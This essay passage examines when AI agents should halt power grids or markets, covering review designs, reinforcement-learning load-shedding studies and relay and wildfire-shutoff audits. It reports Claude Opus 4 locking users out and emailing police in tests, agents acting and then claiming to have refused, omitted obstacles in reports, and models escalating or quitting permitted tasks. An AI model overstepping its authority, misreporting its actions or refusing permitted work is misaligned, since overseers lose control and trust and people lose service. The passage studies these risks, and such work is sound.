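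FirstEnergy's dispatchers had the authority to shed load, and industry rules also made it their responsibility. The Task Force concluded that shedding 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line tripped at 16:05:57 could have averted the 2003 blackout. The latest time they could have acted is less certain, because the Task Force also wrote that even a large cut might have come too late by 15:46.

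Cutting power earlier would also have affected fewer people. The investigators' modelling indicates that a cut of 1,000 megawatts or less before 15:41 would have kept Sammis-Star in service. Waiting another 25 minutes raised the cut needed to 1,500 megawatts. Waiting for a review can therefore increase the harm the halt itself causes, which the simple formula leaves out.

An agent might have recognised the emergency sooner, because FirstEnergy's computers went on collecting mostly valid data after the alarms failed. But an agent that relied on the alarm feed or on the regional coordinator's model of the grid would have been as badly informed as the operators. The model was effectively out of service for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off its automatic updates to fix a fault, then gone to lunch without switching them back on.

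Even a correct order to disconnect customers could have been slow to carry out, because FirstEnergy had few breakers it could use to do this remotely and its emergency plan relied on calling out staff. NERC later required FirstEnergy to be able to shed 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron within ten minutes of an order. Without equipment that can carry out an order quickly, an operator gains little from an agent that decides in seconds.

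### Blame for the person who says yes

FirstEnergy's operators failed to shed load mainly because they didn't understand what was happening. The Task Force also worried that operators who did understand might hesitate for fear of lawsuits or retaliation. It recommended that lawmakers and regulators protect anyone who sheds load under approved guidelines, and say publicly that doing so isn't a sign of failure.

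A follow-up report that the U.S. Department of Energy published in 2006 concluded that legal protection for those who shed load needed no further action. Canadian authorities considered their existing protection adequate, and some American state regulators had informally said the same about theirs. But the report called retaliation a "powerful disincentive" to shedding load when the grid needs it.

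A person who approves an agent's halts would be under the same pressure. If the halt proves needless, thousands of customers will know that someone cut off their power, and the records will show who approved it. If the person refuses and the grid later collapses, there will usually be many other causes to blame. This gives the person a reason to refuse in doubtful cases, which raises *m*. Legal protection should therefore cover people who approve an agent's halt in good faith, not just those who order one themselves.

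### Approval, veto or review afterwards

An operator can require a person's approval before the agent halts the infrastructure, let a person veto the halt within a time limit, or let the agent halt at once and have a person review it afterwards. The choice matters most when nobody answers, because a halt that needs approval won't happen, while one subject only to a veto will go ahead when the time limit passes.

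Suppose the reviewer in the example has two minutes to respond. If the reviewer always answers, approval and veto work equally well, with an average loss of 4.5 per alarm, compared with 5 for halting at once without review. If the reviewer fails to answer one time in five, the average loss rises to 13.6 with approval first but only to 4.8 with a veto. Approval does worse because half of the unanswered alarms are real emergencies, and the system keeps running through all of them.

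If no human responds, the decision whether to halt is the same as before, because nobody has added any evidence. The system should halt if the probability of an emergency is above the usual threshold, *C*/(*C* + *L*), which is about 9 percent here, and carry on if it is below.

Asking a person can still be useful when the probability of a real emergency is below the 9 percent threshold. At a probability of 5 percent, a hundred alarms include 5 real emergencies and 95 false alarms. The reviewer would approve halts for nearly all of the real emergencies and 19 of the false alarms, so about a fifth of the approved halts would be needed, well above the threshold. An agent with a good reviewer can therefore usefully raise concerns that are too weak for it to act on alone.

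For a review that takes three minutes, the example gives these ranges:

| Probability of an emergency | Best arrangement | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | No alarm | No halt |
| 2% to 9% | Approval first | No halt |
| 9% to 50% | Veto within three minutes | The halt goes ahead |
| Above 50% | Halt at once, review afterwards | The halt lasts until it expires |

The ranges depend on the size of the halt. If a false halt causes a loss of 50 instead of 10, a three-minute review is worthwhile until the probability that the danger is real reaches 83 percent, so large halts should usually wait for a person when there is time. An agent that overestimates the danger could skip a review it needs. Operators can guard against this by requiring review of any halt above a fixed size, whatever probability the agent reports.

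OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a default to stop for the company's own agents. Responders must pause activity that sets off its most serious alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company eventually wants to automate this job fully. Thirty minutes would be far too long for many emergencies on a grid, so the time limit has to depend on how quickly the danger develops.

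Veto windows create another problem in markets. If traders learn that a halt will begin in three minutes unless someone cancels it, they have three minutes to sell. The exchange could keep the countdown secret, but a leak would give some traders an unfair advantage. It is better to pause trading immediately for a short time and have a person decide during the pause whether to extend it. The pause has drawbacks, but prices on that exchange can't fall further while the person decides.

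The same approach can work elsewhere if a small halt slows the damage. An agent might block one suspicious connection, or shed the first few percent of load, and then ask a person about the rest. This lowers *h*, the harm from each minute of waiting, so the person can spend longer on the larger decision.

### Reviewers who stop checking

All of this depends on the reviewer actually checking. *Automation bias* is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. FirstEnergy's operators showed a form of it, with no AI involved, when they took their silent alarms as proof that the callers were wrong. An agent that writes fluent explanations could be even harder to doubt.

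CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may overlook a danger that it misses and lose the manual skills they need when it fails. The guidance doesn't measure how often this happens, but the formula gives an idea of the possible harm. Suppose a reviewer approves almost everything, catching only one false alarm in ten and never vetoing a needed halt. If an emergency is as likely as not, requiring this reviewer's approval is worthwhile only if the review takes less than a minute.

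Too many false alarms can create the opposite habit, of rejecting every alarm. The single detector described earlier is right about once in 105 alarms, so a reviewer who rejected them all would be correct 99 percent of the time but would also veto the one real emergency of the year. The agencies point out that false alarms distract operators and add to their mental load, which can lead to further mistakes. An operator therefore has to improve a poor detector before adding a person to check it.

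Reviewers also need evidence that doesn't come from the agent, or they will probably repeat its mistakes. After the 2003 blackout, the Task Force recommended that control rooms have a map board of the whole system, with data feeds independent of the main computer system. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check an AI's output against other sensors and even their own senses. A reviewer with three minutes doesn't have time to look for independent evidence, so that evidence should already be on the screen when the alarm arrives.

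Practice helps with both judgment and speed. FirstEnergy's operators had learned on the job and had no simulator training for emergencies. In response to the blackout, NERC required everyone who operated or monitored the main grid in real time to have at least five days of training and drills with realistic simulations. Operators who use an agent could run similar drills that mix false alarms with real emergencies, without telling the reviewers which are which. They could also run some drills with the agent switched off so that staff keep their manual skills.

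The drills would also provide estimates of *r*, *m* and *T*, which are otherwise guesses. People probably do better in a drill than in a real emergency at four in the morning, so the estimates will be optimistic. If reviewers take six minutes even in a drill, when a review justifies a delay of only three, the operator should drop the approval requirement and have people set tighter limits on the agent's halts beforehand.

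## Training and testing an agent to halt rarely and correctly

If an emergency leaves no time for human review, the outcome depends heavily on the agent's own threshold for halting. Designers have to train the agent towards the right threshold and then test whether they succeeded. Real emergencies are too rare to learn from, so the agent has to practise in a simulator, which never matches the real system exactly. The training has to penalise false halts as well as missed ones.

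### Pricing both errors

Agents that control simulated grids usually learn by *reinforcement learning*. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The reward is the only part of the training that represents what the designers want, so it has to include the whole trade-off between the two errors.

Suppose the agent's readings are calm, doubtful or alarming, and the probability of an emergency is 1, 10 or 60 percent respectively. Correct decisions earn zero, and each kind of mistake earns a penalty. An agent that maximises its average reward will halt when the probability of an emergency exceeds the usual threshold, calculated from the penalties instead of the real losses.

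| Penalty for a false halt | Penalty for a missed halt | Threshold | Calm (1%) | Doubtful (10%) | Alarming (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4.8% | Carry on | Halt | Halt |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | Halt | Halt | Halt |
| 100 | 1 | 99% | Carry on | Carry on | Carry on |

The agent halts constantly, even when the readings are calm, if the penalty for a missed halt is 1,000, and it never halts if the penalty for a false halt is 100. The training has worked in both cases, but the penalties are set wrong. Designers can easily make this mistake, for instance by choosing a huge penalty for blackouts because blackouts are terrible, without asking how many needless halts it would justify.

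*Real-Time Cascade Mitigation in Power Systems Using Influence Graph* (2025) describes a controller trained to stop failures from spreading across a grid. The controller reduced load shedding only slightly because the reward gave lost load less weight than stopping the cascade.

### Too much practice at emergencies

Even with the right penalties, an agent can learn the wrong threshold if emergencies are too common in its training. In the running example, 1 in 100,000 five-minute windows contains an emergency, so a million realistic windows would include only about ten. Designers therefore add many more emergencies.

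The single detector in that example is 990 times as likely to sound in an emergency as in a quiet window. In service, about 1 percent of its alarms are for real emergencies. If half of the training scenarios are emergencies, 99.9 percent of its alarms in training are real. An agent that learned from those scenarios would halt whenever the detector sounded, and in service it would order about 101 false halts for each needed one.

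Designers can correct for this by giving each quiet scenario about 100,000 times as much weight, to match the actual frequency of quiet windows. But training tends to become erratic when a few outcomes carry enormous weights. It may be better to train the model only to judge how strongly the readings point to an emergency, and to leave the base rate and the cost ratio to a short formula outside the model. People can then read the threshold and change it without retraining the model. This separation is harder when the agent has to choose a series of actions, such as which customers to disconnect and in what order.

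### Load shedding learned in simulation

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt at such a series of actions in *Adaptive Power System Emergency Control using Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network on a simulated grid with 39 connection points. The danger was that a short circuit would stall the motors in home air conditioners, making voltage recover too slowly. Ten times a second, the controller could disconnect a fifth of the original load at any of three places, or do nothing.

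The reward penalized low voltage and lost load separately. The penalty was 26 points per step at each monitored point where the voltage was too low by 10 percent of the normal level, and 150 points for each unit of load shed. If any voltage was still below 95 percent of normal more than four seconds after the fault had cleared, the reward was −1,000. Huang and colleagues found a plausible range for the weights by trying random actions in the simulator. They then trained the controller with several combinations and kept the one that performed best. This is a reasonable way to find weights that train well, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether 150 points is a fair penalty for cutting off people's power.

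Researchers, mainly from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, tested the controller on 960 new scenarios. In the 462 that needed load shedding, it earned a higher reward than ordinary relays 92 percent of the time. It also did better than a conventional program that searches for the best action using a model of the grid, in 57 percent of cases when that model was accurate and in 91 percent when two figures for the air conditioners were off by a tenth. The controller needed 0.13 seconds of computing, compared with almost 24 seconds for the conventional program. PNNL (2019) announced that the method could cut the number of affected customers by 20 to 65 percent in a test environment.

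These results provide little evidence about false halts. The other 498 scenarios needed no load shedding, and the paper doesn't report how often the controller shed load in them anyway. Even if it never did, 498 trials without a mistake would rule out only error rates above about 0.6 percent. In the running example, a false halt in 0.6 percent of windows would mean more than 600 a year.

The reward also penalises voltages only when they are too low. Voltage was too high in the 2025 Iberian blackout, so the readings would have earned the maximum reward while generators were disconnecting. The tests on inaccurate air-conditioner figures are useful, but they can't reveal a danger that nobody put in the simulator or the reward.

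*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to avoid guessing how large a penalty should be, by adjusting it during training. After each round, the penalty's weight doubled if the voltage had broken the rules after any simulated fault, and halved if it hadn't. The resulting controller followed the voltage rules better than one trained the ordinary way, including after a short circuit at a location not used in training.

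Under this method, the weight settles only when about half of the training rounds contain a violation, because a run of rounds without violations shrinks it until they return. Many of those violations come from experimental variants of the controller, so the finished controller may be much safer, but designers still have to check that it is. The weight also rises only when voltages are unsafe, which here mostly happens because the agent sheds too little load or sheds it too late. To discourage needless blackouts, designers could add a second weight that rises whenever the agent sheds load on a healthy grid.

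Later studies used larger grids and harder conditions. *Towards Intelligent Emergency Control for Large-scale Power Systems* (2024) tested a learned controller on a synthetic Texas grid with more than 3,000 connection points. The controller shed 26 percent less load and did better than rule-based control in 99.7 percent of 56,000 scenarios.

*Multi-objective deep reinforcement learning for frequency emergency control* (2026), from Xi'an Jiaotong University and the State Grid Corporation of China, describes a controller that both adjusts generators and sheds load. On a 39-point grid, it kept the frequency above 59.58 hertz, where 60 is normal. It still worked with faults in new places, with demand between 90 and 110 percent of the training level, and with messages that arrived up to 0.8 seconds late. It also shed much less load than an earlier learned controller.

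Which load an agent sheds matters as much as how much it sheds. *Machine-Learning Driven Load Shedding to Mitigate Instability Attacks in Power Grids* (2025) found that disconnecting the same customers on a small simulated grid stopped one attack but made another worse. The study also trained a program to recognise safe disconnections. When the program marked a disconnection as safe, it was right 95 percent of the time, but it found only 68 percent of the safe ones. An agent that relied on it would sometimes make an unsafe disconnection and sometimes do nothing when a safe option existed.

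All of these results come from simulations. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) warns that policies trained on one grid frequently fail on others, and that standard reinforcement learning gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, especially in rare disturbances. It recommends surrounding the learned policy with a safety gate, which can block a bad order but can't order a halt when the agent fails to.

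### Warning people on a limited budget

An agent that can't solve a problem may still be able to warn someone in time. The Learning to Run a Power Network contest, in which AI agents operate a simulated grid, tested this in 2021. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes how the contest discouraged agents from raising an alarm at every sign of trouble.

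Each agent had a budget that represented the human operator's attention. Raising an alarm used one unit, and the agent could do so only if it had a full unit left. It regained 1.5 units a day while it stayed silent, up to a maximum of three, so replacing the unit used by an alarm took 16 hours.

If the grid then failed, only warnings sent between 10 minutes and an hour beforehand counted. Later warnings would leave no time to study the problem, and earlier ones would be too vague. The agent earned the full 100 points for a warning that came 35 minutes ahead and named the right part of the grid. It lost 200 points if the grid failed without a valid warning.

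An agent also earned 100 points if the grid didn't fail. Without this rule, agents might have gained points by predicting a failure and then letting it happen. Marot and colleagues looked for signs of this in the weeks that the best agents failed, and found none.

The agents faced 24 simulated weeks in which an opponent program disconnected a power line about once a day. The two best agents each got through 16 of them. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four. Many of the failures without a valid warning came within 10 minutes of the opponent disconnecting an important line, so the agent could have given one only by foreseeing the disconnection.

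The winner searched for a sequence of up to four actions that would relieve an overload. It raised an alarm only if it couldn't find one, according to *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the field. The runner-up reacted more readily to overloads and used up its budget faster. In one simulated January week, it sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the grid failed, which was too early to count, and didn't have enough budget left to send another. The winner kept the grid running for almost that whole week and still had the budget to give a valid warning before the grid failed.

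The winner still raised a lot of alarms, averaging 0.63 a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, and it gave a valid warning for five failures. Some of the other alarms may have been sensible, because the agent then fixed the problem. Marot and colleagues nonetheless concluded that neither agent was trustworthy enough yet.

They also found that a more capable agent can be harder to supervise. A simple alarm rule gave valid warnings in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when they attached it to an agent that did nothing, but in only 10 when the agent took expert corrective action. Simulating the loss of vulnerable lines in advance raised these figures to 21 and 13. An agent that fixes the easy problems fails only on the hard ones, which are more difficult to predict.

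The contest tested warnings but did not test halts. Agents couldn't use load shedding, because any loss of supply to customers ended the scenario as a failure. A similar budget could discourage an agent from ordering too many halts, but running out of halts would be more dangerous than running out of warnings. A person or simple relays would then have to take over, as they would if the agent reached a cap on disconnected load.

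### When language models act and when they ask

A language model already has some threshold for acting before anyone trains it for a control room. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured this hidden threshold in eight models, using four main datasets. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking or a lender would approve a loan, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a human.

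Each question came with a hint of known accuracy, for instance that 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loans. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared hints of different accuracy to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half of its decisions. The higher this threshold, the more the model tends to escalate rather than act.

The thresholds ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to more than 100 percent for two other models, which would apparently escalate most decisions even if their predictions were certain to be right. GPT-5-nano, from the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91 percent. Neither a model's size nor its architecture predicted its threshold. An operator who replaces one model with another can therefore unintentionally change how readily the agent acts.

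The models also estimated their own accuracy poorly, and were overconfident in 66 percent of cases. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of its accuracy was 80 percent, close to the actual 78 percent, but for some groups of questions its estimate was as much as 38 points too low or 27 points too high.

Much smaller errors would ruin a decision about whether to halt. With a threshold of 4.8 percent, an agent that overestimated every probability by five percentage points would always halt, and one that underestimated them by five points would not halt until the true probability was almost 10 percent.

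DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the thresholds. If a wrong action is four times as bad as asking a human, the model should act only when it is at least 75 percent likely to be right. The table shows how often two models made the correct choice.

| | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 64.7% | 62.0% |
| Told the costs | 75.8% | 63.9% |
| More reasoning | 73.2% | 61.9% |
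| Told the costs, with more reasoning | 87.1% | 78.8% |

Fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, worked even better. The examples showed Qwen3.5-9B how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. It then made the correct choice almost every time, even on a dataset about film preferences that it had not been trained on. Without the hint, it made up an accuracy figure and chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time.

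None of these tasks was an infrastructure emergency. The fine-tuned model did well because it was given the exact probability it needed, which is the hardest number to obtain. Nobody can give an agent the exact probability that a grid is about to collapse, but operators can at least supply the measured false alarm rate of each detector and an estimate of how often emergencies occur. The study also assigns a fixed penalty to asking a human, whereas in an emergency the harm from asking grows with every minute that nobody answers.

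### Knowing when not to act

An agent with halting authority also has to notice when the reasons for acting no longer hold. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated tasks. The two tasks in a pair were almost identical, but one contained a reason not to proceed, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. An agent got credit for a pair only if it handled both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

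The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 percent of the pairs right. On average, the models were right in 80.6 percent of the cases where they should act and 59.1 percent of the cases where they should hold back. If the two skills were independent, models with those averages would get about 48 percent of the pairs right. The actual average was 45.7 percent, so being good at one seems to give a model no advantage at the other.

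The models did worst on conflicting evidence, getting only 28 percent of pairs correct. That is worrying for halts, because sensors often disagree in an emergency. When the reason to hold back emerged only during the task, 74 percent of failures were cases where the agent received the relevant information and carried on anyway. The models were also no more careful when a task involved changing something than when it only involved writing a report.

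In 2.6 percent of the runs in which the agent should have held back, it acted and then claimed to have refused. Operators therefore need to check which commands an agent sent, and not rely on its own account.

Companies have since released newer models, which may do better. But Liu and colleagues found that while newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at holding back, newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become worse at it and better at acting.

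Designers could test a halting agent with the same kind of pairs. They might take a recorded disturbance that required a halt and change one decisive reading so that a halt was no longer needed. An agent that reacted only to the general look of an emergency would halt in both versions.

Clear instructions can make agents more cautious. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with risky gaps in the instructions. Telling the models that they could quit raised their average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Telling them when they had to quit raised it by 0.40 and lowered their helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues blame a "compulsion to act" for the weak effect of only giving models the option to quit. Another language model assigned all the scores, so the exact figures are somewhat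 uncertain.

The effect varied a lot between models. Claude 4 Sonnet's safety score rose from 1.0 to 2.2, and it quit 72 percent of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the same instructions.

These instructions would be dangerous for an agent with a duty to halt, because doing nothing in an emergency can be unsafe. They required the model to quit if it couldn't rule out negative consequences from its next action. Every halt has negative consequences, so an agent that took the rule literally would quit in every emergency and leave the system running.

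### Developers' rules on drastic action

AI companies also tell their models to be careful about drastic action. Anthropic's constitution describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave. In the January 2026 version, the company tells Claude to prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over unauthorised drastic action. It also forbids Claude to attack critical infrastructure, including power grids and financial systems, whatever its instructions.

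OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised in October 2026. Its foundation is faithfulness to human intent. A model should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people want, within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the report on the model's safety tests, gives good reason for such rules. In test scenarios where the model found serious wrongdoing by its users, had access to a command line and had instructions to take initiative, it sometimes locked users out of systems or emailed the media and the police. Locking users out is a halt that nobody authorised, and the model could have been wrong about the wrongdoing.

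Later reports suggest that the problem persists, mostly in a different form. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) reported that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer work without asking first. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that its GPT-6.2 models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. An agent that shut down infrastructure without mentioning a missing sensor could mislead the person reviewing its decision.

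### Can a cautious model have a duty to halt?

A general reluctance to act alone is compatible in principle with a duty to halt, because an agent that halts within its written authority isn't acting alone. People have already decided that it should halt in such cases. The agent's behaviour should depend on both the evidence and its authority:

| | The halt is within its authority | The halt is outside its authority |
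|---|---|---|
| Strong enough evidence of an emergency | Order the halt | Report the danger and ask |
| Evidence too weak | Carry on | Carry on |

Training may not separate these cases neatly. A model trained on thousands of examples of stopping to ask for permission may do the same while a grid is collapsing, even though it already has permission. It may also refuse to disconnect a district because the command looks like an attack on infrastructure. Training the model to halt infrastructure without hesitation could instead make it more willing to lock people out of systems it has no authority over.

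It is uncertain how well either lesson would carry over to a real emergency. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports some encouraging experiments on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero in one test of fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma. Training directly on cases like those in the test also improved the test score, but it didn't improve results in separate audits. Similarly, training an agent on simulated blackouts might improve its performance in those simulations but do little to prepare it for anything else.

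Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on how models function internally, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither work studied halts, but both give operators a reason not to assume that a model which behaves well in ordinary work will also behave well in a kind of emergency it has never encountered.

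Operators can rely less on the model's character by dividing the work. The language model can gather evidence and estimate how strongly it points to an emergency, while a simpler program applies the threshold, checks the agent's authority and orders the halt. If the model refuses or fails to answer, the program can fall back on fixed rules. This won't help if the model's estimate is wrong, but it prevents the model's general reluctance to act from silently overriding the operator's decision about when to halt.

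Designers can also test whether the training carries over to new types of emergency by leaving some types out of it entirely. An agent might practise on overloaded lines and falling frequency, then face rising voltage or forged data for the first time in the test. If it does much worse on the new types, the operator should limit its halting authority to the types it has practised on and have it escalate the rest.

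## Auditing halts, and halts that should have happened

Once an agent is in service, its operator has to check whether its decisions were right. If the agent cuts off a district and the grid survives, nobody can observe whether the grid would have survived without the halt. If the agent should have ordered a halt and didn't, there is no order to review, and investigators may blame the damage entirely on whatever broke first.

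Judging each halt by its outcome would also punish a good agent, because most halts ordered near the threshold turn out to be unnecessary. To assign blame, an auditor has to ask whether the evidence at the time justified the halt. The auditor also has to ask, separately, whether the halt was needed, given everything learned since. Over many decisions, the answers to this second question show whether the agent's estimates are accurate. If the agent estimated a 5 percent chance of an emergency on 200 occasions, about ten of them should have been real emergencies.

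### Reconstructing what didn't happen

An auditor can start by replaying the recorded readings through the agent to see whether it would make the same decision again, and whether it would have decided differently if a faulty sensor had been working. To find missed halts, the auditor should replay every serious disturbance, including those in which the agent did nothing, and look for the first moment when the evidence justified a halt.

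A replay can't show what would have followed a different decision, so the auditor also needs a simulator. Investigators of the 2003 blackout used one to estimate how much load FirstEnergy should have shed, and by when. Because many details are uncertain, the auditor should simulate many versions of the event. Suppose an agent sheds load, and the auditor runs 1,000 simulations of the next hour in which it doesn't. If the grid collapses in 150 of them, the halt was justified even though the grid would probably have survived without it, because a 15 percent chance of collapse is well above the 4.8 percent threshold.

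The auditor and the agent should use different simulators. If both simulators contain the same wrong line ratings, the auditor will approve the agent's mistakes, as Rafy's safety gate did. The auditor can test their own simulator by comparing its predictions with what happened in past disturbances where nobody intervened.

Near misses provide more cases to study. Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026) found no incidents involving large electricity users serious enough to require a report, but its routine monitoring found 12 incidents in which such users failed to keep running normally through a disturbance. An agent's near misses would include cases where its estimate almost reached the threshold, or where a person or backup relay acted first.

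For small halts, an operator could choose at random whether to halt in the cases closest to the threshold, then compare the outcomes to see what the halts achieve. The operator loses little by doing this, because halting and carrying on do equal harm on average at the threshold. This would be reasonable for blocking suspicious network connections, but few people would accept it for a city's electricity.

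### How North America reviews relay trips

Owners of protective relays already have to review both kinds of error. NERC's mandatory standard *Protection System Misoperation Identification and Correction* (PRC-004) defines a *misoperation* as a failure of the protection on a piece of equipment to operate as intended. It counts unnecessary trips, failed trips and slow trips, whether or not there was a fault. A trip counts as slow only if the delay caused the protection on other equipment to operate. A broken relay doesn't count if another relay protecting the same line worked as intended. An unnecessary trip also doesn't count if staff caused it during on-site maintenance when there was no fault.

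After a protection system opens a breaker, the breaker's owner has 120 days to determine whether its equipment misoperated. Once the owner of the faulty equipment finds a cause, it has 60 days to write a plan to correct the problem and to check whether its other equipment has the same problem. It can instead explain why a correction is beyond its control or wouldn't make the grid more reliable.

A relay's failure to trip often leaves a trace. A backup relay should trip instead, and its owner must then notify the owner of the equipment it was backing up. A review also starts if a person opens a breaker because the protection didn't. If neither happens, nothing in the standard starts a review. A backup trip can likewise reveal that an agent missed something, which is a good reason to keep simple relays in place behind it.

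PRC-004 might not cover an agent. The standard excludes *remedial action schemes*, which respond automatically to conditions on the wider grid, for instance by disconnecting generators or customers. It also applies only to companies that own transmission, generation or distribution equipment. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports that data-centre customers twice cut their own demand by more than 1,000 megawatts in 2025. NERC has proposed a new category of regulated company that would include some of these customers. Until such rules take effect, a data centre's agent could disconnect a load equal to the output of a large power station without a review under PRC-004.

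### What the relay figures show

NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counted 1,085 misoperations in 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. Human error accounted for 43 percent of the 2024 misoperations, and incorrect settings alone for 26 percent. Misoperations contributed to 34 of the year's 60 reportable transmission events.

Regional figures for 2025 are less encouraging. In Texas, the misoperation rate rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent. ReliabilityFirst oversees reliability in much of the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic region. Its *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) reports more misoperations in 2025 and a rise in incorrect settings since 2023, though it describes the overall rate as fairly constant since 2022.

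A low overall error rate can hide the more dangerous errors. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026), which covers the western grid, rated relays green for the last quarter of 2025 because only 4.3 percent of operations were misoperations. But six of the 53 misoperations were failed or slow trips during a fault, more than in a typical quarter. WECC considers these more severe than unnecessary trips because the fault stays on the grid longer.

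The misoperation rate, which is misoperations as a share of all relay operations, can also rise because conditions improve. In the north-east, it rose from 8.3 percent in 2023 to 12.3 percent in 2024. Misoperations increased from 145 to 191, while total operations fell. NERC attributes that fall to better conditions, tree-trimming or investment. With fewer faults, relays make fewer correct trips, so each mistake is a larger share of the total. An agent's operator should report false halts per year and the share of emergencies missed instead of a rate like this.

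Auditors should pay particular attention to how people configure an agent. In WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025), incorrect settings caused 41 percent of misoperations, and their number had risen by 60 percent in a year. Possible reasons include engineers' unfamiliarity with new digital relays and the loss of experienced staff. An agent has far more to configure than a relay, including its permissions, limits and data labels.

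NERC also scores each misoperation from about 0.3 to 1 according to its likely impact on the grid. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) describes one that scored 0.94 because protection failed to disconnect a generator during a fault, after staff had left equipment in the wrong state. The score is higher if nobody knows the cause, since it could happen again. A similar score for an agent's halts could include how many customers lost service and for how long.

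Relay owners do much of the reporting themselves. In ReliabilityFirst's region, engineers from other companies review the reports every quarter and suggest corrections, but owners often decline to make them. An operator who has bought an expensive agent would also have reason to describe a false halt as a reasonable precaution, so somebody else should have the final say on how to classify it.

### California's wildfire shutoffs

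Strong winds can knock down power lines and start fires, so Californian utilities sometimes cut power to customers in advance. These *public safety power shutoffs* resemble an agent's decisions more than relay trips do, because the utility has to judge the risk of a fire that hasn't started.

The utilities consider wind forecasts, humidity and the dryness of vegetation. By 2021, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the largest of them, was also using machine-learning models trained on past weather, outages and fires. One estimated the chance that wind would cause a fault and start a fire, and another the chance that such a fire would become catastrophic. Staff still decided which lines to switch off, using the combined probability as a guide.

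Suppose a power line serves 5,000 customers, a catastrophic fire would cost $5 billion, and the model puts the chance of one at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss from leaving the line on is $500,000. A shutoff is worthwhile if it costs customers less than $100 each on average, so the decision depends as much on the harm of losing power as on the fire model. The model is also hard to check at such low probabilities. It would take about 30,000 comparable days without a catastrophic fire to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below 1 in 10,000.

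The California Public Utilities Commission reviews whether each shutoff was reasonable. Under rules it extended to all large private utilities in 2018, a utility must report within ten business days why it cut the power, which customers lost it, and what wind damage it found on the lines. The reviewers consider whether the utility had good reason to expect dangerous winds and whether it tried other measures first.

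The damage reports partly solve the problem of judging a successful halt. Crews inspect the lines before restoring power, and a branch lying across a wire is good evidence that the line could have started a fire. It isn't proof, because the branch might not have caused a spark. A line without damage might also have been dangerous when the utility decided to cut power.

In May 2021, a judge at the commission penalised PG&E $106 million for its handling of shutoffs in autumn 2019. PG&E had already given customers $86 million in bill credits at the governor's demand, so the decision added only $20 million. The company's website was down or unusable for most of one shutoff, and its outage maps were inaccurate. Over three shutoffs, it gave no advance warning to about 50,000 customers, along with 1,100 on a scheme for people with medical needs. The penalty was for how PG&E carried out the shutoffs,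 so a utility could incur one even if every shutoff had prevented a fire.

In a separate decision on the choice to cut power, CPUC (2021) announced in June that California's three largest private utilities had, to differing degrees, failed to reasonably consider the dangers of the 2019 shutoffs. The commission barred them from collecting revenue from customers for electricity left unsold during future shutoffs until they could show that they were weighing public harm better. That gives them a reason to order fewer shutoffs, though the revenue is much smaller than the harm to a customer who depends on a medical device. The commission also supported a standard template for the ten-day reports, which makes shutoffs easier to compare.

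These reports can easily omit shutoffs that nobody ordered. The Kincade fire started in PG&E's territory in October 2019, burned more than 77,000 acres and destroyed nearly 374 structures. PG&E said at the time that it had turned off distribution lines in the area but left transmission lines on because the forecast winds did not meet its criteria for shutting those off. The CPUC later approved $125 million in penalties and disallowed costs for violations related to the fire's ignition. An audit of only completed shutoffs would have missed the decision to leave the transmission lines on. California's utilities could cover such cases by also reporting lines that came close to meeting the criteria.

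### Why three clean years prove so little

In *shadow running*, an agent records the halts it would have ordered but has no power to order them. Because the system keeps running, auditors can see whether an emergency follows, unless a relay or an operator steps in. They lose this evidence once the agent can order halts itself.

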